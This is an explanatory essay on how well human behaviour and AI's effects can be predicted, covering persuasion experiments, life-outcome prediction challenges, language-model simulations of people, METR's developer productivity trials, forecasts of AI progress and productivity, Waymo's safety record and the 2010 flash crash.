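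Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The two treatments differed in several ways, including how directly the chatbot argued and how much of the conversation was about the policy, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered most. But the gap between the results does mean that nobody can forecast the effect of months of ordinary use from that of one intense conversation.

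Effects also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI moved people's views by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points of this remained when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. About 15% of the effect had survived. If each new conversation adds 12.9 points and 15% of the accumulated effect lasts until the next one, the total never rises above about 15 points, however many conversations follow:

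12.9 / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 15.2

The effect on an electorate also depends on how many people take part. If 5% of voters have an open conversation that moves them by 21 points, the average across all voters moves by about 1 point. Covert persuasion at the measured strength would have to reach every voter to move the average that much. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

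*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI beats expert persuaders in studies, but that there is no evidence of comparable effects in the real world. This lack of evidence is good evidence against huge effects but weak evidence against small ones, because an ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and would not reveal a one-point shift.

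The eight-week experiment also measured each person's change of view, but not what happened when participants talked to their friends. In the music experiment, people's reactions to one another's choices could turn a song's early lead into lasting success. Nobody can tell from individual changes alone whether friends would spread a one-point shift or cancel it out.

### The feedback loop and how to measure it

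In all these experiments, the AI models or bots stayed the same, so none of the experiments tested the full feedback loop that Pedreschi and colleagues call *human-AI coevolution*, in which an AI learns from choices it has already influenced.

One of their examples is a shop that recommends what similar customers have bought, which can increase the variety of products each customer buys while reducing the variety bought by all customers together. Suppose three people each buy a different book, but after following recommendations, they each buy the same two bestsellers. Each customer now buys two titles instead of one, but the number of different titles the shop sells falls from three to two. A forecaster who studied customers one at a time would have correctly predicted more variety for each person, but wrongly predicted more for the shop as well.

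Retraining can make such effects grow. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of software that sends police officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime, then learns from the crimes they record there. Over time, the simulated pattern of crime became unrealistic compared with the historical data. The researchers who built the simulation explained this with urn models like the one for the two songs. If two districts have equal crime but officers find it only where the software sends them, an early surplus of records in one district can perpetuate itself. They also proposed a correction that makes the software less likely to send officers back to a district as their discoveries there enter the data.

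To measure the loop on a real platform, researchers would need to know, for every round, what the AI recommended, how users reacted, and how developers retrained the AI on those reactions. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the available data usually show only what users chose. Researchers can't tell from such data whether 100 people bought a book because they wanted it or because the AI kept showing it to them.

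An ordinary trial that compares two versions of a recommender may not be enough, because if both groups' choices help to train the same AI, each group influences what the other sees. The music experiment suggests a better test. A company could divide its users into several separate groups, give each group its own copy of the AI, and retrain each copy only on that group's choices. Other groups would use copies that never change. If the groups with retrained copies drifted further apart than the others, the extra drift would measure how much unpredictability retraining adds. Repeating the measurement after each round would show how soon the groups diverge, and so how far ahead a forecast could be useful.

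Only the platforms can easily run such a test, because they own both the data and the AI. Pedreschi and colleagues hoped that the European Union's Digital Services Act would give outside researchers more access, but wrote that it was still unclear how this would work.

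## Predicting people from data and by simulation

The argument against predicting people and AI together starts from the premise that human behaviour is hard to model. Researchers can measure how hard it is by giving forecasters detailed records of many people, holding back what happened next, and counting the errors. More recently, they have asked language models to simulate people and compared the results with what real people do.

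### Six outcomes at age 15

Matthew Salganik, who led the music-chart experiment, also helped organise the best-known test of this kind, the Fragile Families Challenge. The Challenge used data from a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits up to the child's ninth year (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*).

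In 2017, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (passion and perseverance), the family's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The teams could train their models on the outcomes of half the families. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen:

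R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. For grades, the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average for every child, since √(1 − 0.19) is 0.90.

The best models were only somewhat better than a simple one with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The simple model beat many of the teams' models. The choice of method also made little difference. All the teams predicted outcomes well for some children and badly for a few, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth.

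*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² values for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because 6% of families in the training data experienced eviction, compared with 21% for job loss and 23% for job training. Predicting that no family would be evicted would be right about 94% of the time but wouldn't help anyone prevent evictions.

Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that the results had left him "really, really surprised". He doubted that a 13,001st variable would make a big difference, but didn't know what would happen with a million times more families. Princeton SPIA (2020) reports that Sara McLanahan, who had worked on the family study since the 1990s, thought the explanation could be either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

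### The semester in the basement

To find out which, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted.

A boy given the pseudonym Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. But in the only term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly, after the period covered by the data available to the teams. Her mother became depressed, and Bella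 eventually dropped out of high school.

Other facts were available when the children were nine, but the survey recorded them too crudely. Hennessey, whose predicted average was 2.71 and actual average was 1.25, said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. That answer did not distinguish her from children with much milder family problems.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

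prediction error = variance among people with identical records + error in estimating their average

They call the first part *irreducible error* (unrelated to computational irreducibility) and the second *learning error*. Data on more families reduces only the learning error. More variables reduce the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Even if an expert picked the 1,000 most useful variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers, and the Challenge supplied known grades for only 2,121 children.

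Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can still estimate a group's average accurately even when its members differ greatly. A school district could therefore forecast next year's average grade well without knowing about Charles's basement.

### Essays by eleven-year-olds

Richer records have produced much higher scores for some outcomes. In *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), the sociologist Tobias Wolfram used a study of British children born in a single week of 1958. At age 11, the children had written about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into numbers, then combined these with teachers' ratings and genetic data.

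| Information used | R² for cognitive ability at 11 | R² for education by age 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic data | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Essay | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Teachers' ratings | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.38 |

A model based on family background, similar to the simple model in the Challenge, had an R² of 0.18 for education, so the new sources roughly doubled the variance explained.

The figure of 0.70 is less of a forecast than it looks, because the children wrote the essays at the same age as they took the ability tests, and an eleven-year-old's essay is partly a test of ability. The 0.38 for education is a real forecast, over 22 years. But a person's highest qualification sums up many years of schooling, whereas the Challenge's grades could depend on one bad term. Motivation and emotional problems remained hard to predict, with R² values below 0.1 from either the essays or the teachers.

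A better method can also help when the data stay the same. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) represented the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey as written sequences of events, such as starting an apprenticeship, marrying or retiring, and trained a language model on them. Given a life up to some point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event in 61.6% of cases, only slightly more often than the best conventional method (58.2%). It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the conventional method.

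Some of those events are easy to predict because institutions set their order. For instance, the next event after the start of military service is almost always its end. The model did much worse at predicting deaths. When a person's next event was death, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, and otherwise nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis.

### Who will have a child

Salganik left open whether data on far more people would help, and that question now has an answer for one outcome. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government registers of the whole population, with about four million people to learn from.

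The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called F1. It combines *precision*, the share of predicted parents who did have a child, with *recall*, the share of actual new parents whom the model identified:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model using the survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Best model using the registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |

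Adjusting for the larger share of new parents in the survey narrows the gap between the two scores to 0.63 against 0.59. The registers still did not give better predictions than the survey, even though they covered millions more people. Adding people beyond about 100,000 hardly improved the register model. A language model and another system designed to read whole life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below an established method.

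Unlike the registers, the survey recorded people's own plans. A model that used only whether respondents intended to have a child, and when, scored 0.64, and most of the competitors' survey models failed to beat it. People's stated intentions may therefore predict what they do better than thousands of other facts about them, at least for something they usually plan.

Good predictions about individuals can still add up to a bad total. The best survey model's precision and recall imply that it predicted about 27% fewer new parents than there were, and the best register model predicted about 16% too many. Its builders weren't trying to get the total right, and a planner would get a better total by adding up calibrated probabilities than by counting yes-or-no predictions. Chance would then matter little if couples decided independently, as with the 10,000 users, and large errors would have to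 come from something that affects many couples at once, such as a recession.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score anyone could have achieved. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and left only conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception to chance. A model with perfect information about the simulated people's plans reached an F1 of 0.94 for the survey if failed contraception caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%. Chance in reproduction alone therefore rules out a perfect score. It accounts for between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the gap between 0.76 and 1, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The rest comes from imperfect data and methods, or from other kinds of chance.

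### Unpredictable with which information?

Someone who knew about the basement could have predicted Charles's grades, even though they were unpredictable from the survey. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) makes this a general argument. It divides the error of a prediction into pure chance and three parts that researchers could in theory remove: a poor model, a poorly measured outcome, and missing or poorly measured information about the person. Researchers cannot observe the part due to chance separately, so when a prediction fails, they can't be sure how much of the error better data or methods would remove. The failure therefore doesn't prove a permanent limit to prediction.

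They also point out that how much chance is involved depends on the question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when.

A single method that reliably predicted school grades would refute the claim that nobody ever can, but a thousand failures wouldn't prove it. Success would also prove the opposite claim, that some future method will work, but no number of failures could refute that claim. Yan and Rahal therefore show that past failures don't prove grades are unpredictable, but they give no evidence that a future method will predict them.

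Both claims become testable when they specify the predictor. For example, anyone with the data can try to refute the claim that nobody can explain more than a quarter of the variance in grades at 15 using this survey up to age nine. The 160 teams tried hard and failed, which is good evidence for the claim, though it would be weaker evidence if they had all used the same method. The claim does not cover a forecaster who also has the child's essays.

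Researchers can also estimate the role of chance without relying on failed forecasts. Salganik used parallel music charts to measure how much the success of the same songs varied when similar groups of people each started from zero. Sivak and colleagues simulated births using medical knowledge about conception. They accept that better biology might make some of what they call chance predictable, but this would require facts about individual cells and monthly cycles that nobody is likely to collect. Their ceiling therefore applies to any realistic forecaster, though perhaps not to one who knew everything.

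The date of the forecast also matters. No survey of Bella at age nine could have recorded her father's later death. A forecaster with his medical records might have given his death a higher probability, but the records would not have helped if he died in an accident.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Choices in a psychology experiment depend on much less than life outcomes, which depend on years of events that nobody controls. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a single model built to predict such choices. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, trained further on 160 experiments written out as text. The experiments contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memorising and learning categories.

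The researchers measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices people actually made by averaging the negative logarithm of that probability. The table shows the result converted back into a kind of average probability. The specialised models are psychologists' theories of particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
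| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

The last row can't be compared with the others, because the chance of guessing an answer correctly depends on the number of options. Centaur did best in every row, even in situations that differed from its training. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the researchers compared them.

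In these tests, Centaur was given each person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Simulating a person from scratch is harder, because the model must continue from its own choices and its errors can build up. Binz and colleagues tried this on three tasks and found that the simulated people resembled real ones. In one gambling task, the simulated people earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for real people.

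*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about Centaur. In a task where the better option suddenly becomes the worse one, some simulated participants never changed their behaviour. In a card-sorting test that was not part of Centaur's training, a specialised model predicted people better, and Centaur kept using old rules more often than people do. So a model can predict someone's next move well and still be a poor substitute for that person over a whole session.

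Other critics doubt how general the model is. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur always performs the same task, which is to continue a story about a person in an experiment. It can therefore predict only patterns of behaviour that remain when researchers turn the experiment into text. Because Centaur accepts only text, *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared it with people on only three tasks.

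Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that the model works as a mind does. This objection matters to a forecaster only when the situation changes, because a model that predicts correctly for the wrong reasons may then stop doing so. Centaur's results with new stories and tasks are evidence that it can still predict behaviour after moderate changes, but the card-sorting test is evidence that it sometimes can't.

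### Simulating particular people

Social scientists simulated people long before language models existed. In agent-based models like Schelling's, the simulated people follow a few fixed rules, and the modeller has to know which rules matter. Public tests of how well these models forecast are rare. One planned competition, to forecast the 2018 Swedish election, was cancelled. A language model can simulate people without hand-written rules by drawing on what it has learned from text about how people talk and act.

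Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 Americans and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the real ones about 69% of the time. The participants themselves gave the same answer only about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the participants. The figure was about 71% for simulations given only each person's age, sex, ethnicity and political views.

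The survey asked about present attitudes, so this was a test of filling in missing answers, not of forecasting. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) reported a harder test. A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular person, built from detailed information about them. In 19 studies, the twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the real people's answers was only about 0.2, so they accounted for about 4% of the variance. Simulations given only people's demographic details were just as accurate.

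These two figures are compatible. If most people give answers close to the average, a simulator that always gives the average answer will be fairly accurate without any information about how people differ. The correlation measures how well the simulator predicts those differences, and it did improve when the twins received more personal information.

Average responses are easier to simulate than individual ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was about as high for experiments whose results were still unpublished, so memorization alone can't explain it.

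A correlation of 0.85 means that the model was good at predicting which treatments would have larger effects. Doubling every predicted effect would not change the correlation, so a forecaster who needs the size of an effect has to check it separately. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) cites other research in which simulations got the direction of an effect right but not its strength. It also cites a test in which GPT-4 failed to reproduce a particular person's answers to psychological questionnaires, despite having extensive information about that person's life.

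### The same experiment with and without people

Gröner and Chiou's own experiment is closer to the problem of predicting people and AI together, because the simulated person had to work with an AI over several rounds. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and the simulated user edited each summary to suit an audience such as young children or busy managers. The researchers tested whether the AI would learn the user's style, so that later summaries needed less editing. They compared an AI that ignored the edits with two that learned from them. One received up to five earlier summaries with the user's edits, and the other kept a list of the user's preferences.

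When GPT-4o also simulated the user, both learning methods did better after a single round than the method that ignored the edits, but neither improved after that. A developer would have concluded that learning was worthwhile and that one example was enough.

The results with 30 real people led to the opposite conclusion. Summaries did not clearly improve when the AI received examples of earlier edits. They did improve when it received the list of preferences, but the researchers distrusted this result because everyone in that group seemed to be simply cutting sentences. The researchers concluded that neither method had shown enough benefit to justify its use.

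The transcripts suggest that the simulation was misleading because GPT-4o's style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made it easier to learn. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people. GPT-4o also did not tire, whereas many people made the smallest change that would do. Similarly, the simulated patients in the medical-advice experiment did better than real patients and varied too little.

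The experiment is too small to settle whether the learning methods work. Each method had 8 to 13 real users, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might imitate people better. The researchers excluded 16 participants who left the first summary unchanged, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. Looser exclusion rules did not change the conclusions much, but a real product would have many such users, and its developer would need a simulator that sometimes makes no edits.

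Running more simulated users would not have revealed the problem. They all came from the same model, so their errors were correlated, like the choices of 10,000 people who consult one AI. If a simulator overstates everyone's willingness to edit by ten percentage points, a million simulated users will give a very precise estimate that is still ten points too high. A few dozen real users give a much less precise estimate, but they can show that the simulator is wrong. *ChatBench* found that recordings of real users can also be used to train a better simulator.

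## Forecasts of AI's effects compared with what happened

Experiments and simulations test predictions under conditions that researchers control. Outside the laboratory, forecasters predict months or years ahead what will happen to a profession, an industry or a whole country. Some of these forecasts were precise enough to check, and several of those were badly wrong, though not all in the same direction.

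### Programmers who expected to be faster

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI speeds up skilled programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The researchers also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict AI's overall effect on how long the tasks took, and offered them more money for better predictions.

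The table converts the results into minutes, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The measurement is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 102 to 139 minutes, but even the lower end is far from the forecasts.

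The developers were much better at predicting how long a task would take than how AI would affect that time. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. They had years of practice, and they found out how long each task took. But they could not see how much time AI saved or added, because they did each task only once, with AI or without it. This may be why they still believed after the trial that AI had made them faster.

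Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that there was less for an AI to add. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster, but those experiments used artificial tasks, so an expert who relied on them would have had good evidence about a different situation.

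### The later trials

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). The interval for the returning developers includes both the 24% saving that developers had forecast in early 2025 and no effect.

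These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it, so the trial missed the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

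Developers had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on those where developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time.

In a newer pilot, METR gave everyone AI and varied the model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). This design avoids the problem of asking people to give up AI, but it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

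A forecast of what AI does for programmers therefore goes out of date quickly. The experts' forecasts were wrong for early 2025, but that doesn't tell us what the effect is now. Programmers' own estimates don't settle it either. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

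### Eighteen months of low forecasts

The experts expected too much of AI in METR's first trial, but most forecasts of AI's abilities over the same period were too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

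| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's tests (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

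The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. One such miss proves little about a forecaster, since events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, but Todd's other misses also came from expecting slower progress than occurred.

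Company leaders' forecasts came closest. According to Todd, the progress they expected within six months took six to 18 months. They had inside information, but they also had a commercial reason to be optimistic, and in a large enough group of forecasters someone will be nearly right by luck. A survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI scored, is better evidence that progress was foreseeable. The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Of the results Epoch AI describes, only the score on a test of hacking skills clearly exceeded expectations, by 20 percentage points.

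The speed of AI research also surprised some forecasters. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

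### When a forecaster can correct the error

A forecaster whose errors are as often too high as too low gains nothing by raising or lowering every forecast. Errors that mostly point one way are different, because the forecaster can remove part of them:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

If three forecasts are 8, 10 and 12 points too low, their average squared error is about 103, and adding ten points to each reduces it to about 2.7. If half of a forecaster's predictions are ten points too high and half are ten points too low, the average squared error is similar, at 100, but shifting every prediction by the same amount would not reduce it.

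A run of low forecasts suggests a bias, but less strongly if the forecasts' errors are correlated. If ten forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten would be too low only about once in 1,000 times. The forecasts Todd scored are not independent, because faster progress in AI raises both test scores and revenue. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, ten forecasts provide about as much information about the average error as 1.8 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A single unexpected jump in the pace of progress could have caused most of the misses.

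Todd could identify the causes of the bias, which is stronger evidence that it was correctable. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. If the outcomes had been impossible to foresee, correcting the method should not have helped.

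The correction works only for the kind of forecast that had the bias. Raising every estimate of AI's benefits in response to Todd's results would have made the forecasts for METR's first trial, which were already too high, even less accurate.

The same forecast can also be too low for a test and too high for real work. By April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks on METR's tests 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on real research tasks at the company that would take a person two to four hours, AI succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI does inside companies, because tests favour tidy tasks with a clear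 right answer.

### From better models to a bigger economy

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which was right, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which has not come true so far. Forecasters did fairly well at predicting AI's effects on the world, because Todd and most others expected no large changes in national output or employment by now, and there have been none.

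Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This growth was close to the average of 2.2% a year since late 2019 and above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A forecast that ignored AI and assumed the recent average would continue would have been off by about 0.1 percentage points.

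U.S. labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, while economists had expected 3.0%, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026). The gap looks larger because these are annual rates. Over the three months, productivity rose by about 0.9%, compared with an expected rise of about 0.7%.

Even $100 billion of yearly revenue is only about a third of 1% of an economy that produces more than $30 trillion a year, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, whereas productivity depends on what they produce with it. A rough calculation shows how a large benefit shrinks on the way to the total:

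gain for the economy ≈ share of work done with AI × saving on that work

Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks took up 5.7% of working hours and AI saved 20% of the time spent on them, it saved about 1.1% of all working hours. A much better model that saved 40% would raise this to 2.3%. The saving adds to output only if people use the saved time to produce something else.

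AI's effect on productivity also depends on how firms adopt it. 冯 (2026) interviewed the economist Jason Furman for the Chinese outlet Yicai in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to explore AI but don't yet produce more, so their productivity has fallen. Most don't use AI on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If those 10% became 20% more productive, another 20% became 5% less productive and the rest didn't change, the average gain across firms of equal size would be 1%. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year as more firms learn to use AI, well below the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

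In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that AI did learn to help interpret scans, but cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them. If AI halves the time per scan and the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He foresaw much of what AI would do but misjudged how hospitals would respond and what else radiologists do.

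Economists can't observe what 2026 would have been like without AI, so they disagree about its contribution even after the event. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think that AI's effect on total productivity has been small, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. AI can also raise national output without making anyone more productive. *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026) describes how data centre construction has propped up growth. Forecasting total output is therefore easier in some ways than forecasting AI's contribution to it.

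### Safe on average, stuck at a roadworks

Some AI systems have worked among people long enough to have a track record, including Waymo's driverless taxis, which share the road with human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026.

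Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, which would mean Waymo's cars had 180. If crashes are independent and conditions stay the same, Waymo's cars will probably have between about 140 and 220 over the next 270 million miles. This forecast doesn't require knowing which driver will run a red light, or when.

The record is much less useful for rarer events. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison.

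On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents added no crashes to its injury statistics. They still had a large effect on the service as a whole, because Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had already paused these rides once in 2026, so a forecaster could have given a second pause a fair probability, but could hardly have predicted the date or place.

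Driverless cars' mistakes are also more correlated than people's. When one person misreads a barrier, the next driver is not much more likely to misread it, but cars with the same software may all do so. Waymo's injury rate has been steady so far in the conditions its cars have driven in. The estimate of 140 to 220 crashes assumes that crashes are independent, so it would no longer apply if a software update introduced a fault that affected every car in heavy rain.

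### Twenty minutes in May 2010

The *flash crash* of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen when that assumption fails. That afternoon, American share indices that were already down by about 4% fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Some shares in large companies briefly traded for a penny.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* is the official account by the staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 pm, a large fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

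High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The seller's program sold faster as volume rose, although few buyers had appeared who would keep the contracts. If traders passing contracts back and forth double the volume from 100,000 a minute to 200,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume sells 18,000 a minute instead of 9,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

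On a calm day, different traders' decisions largely offset each other. In a crash, they react to the same falling price, and many withdraw together. Suppose 1,000 trading programs each decide whether to sell. If the correlation between their decisions rises from 0 to 0.3 while each program sells as often as before, the typical swing in total sales becomes about 17 times as large, by the same formula as for the 10,000 AI users. A forecaster who had data only from calm days would think a swing of that size practically impossible.

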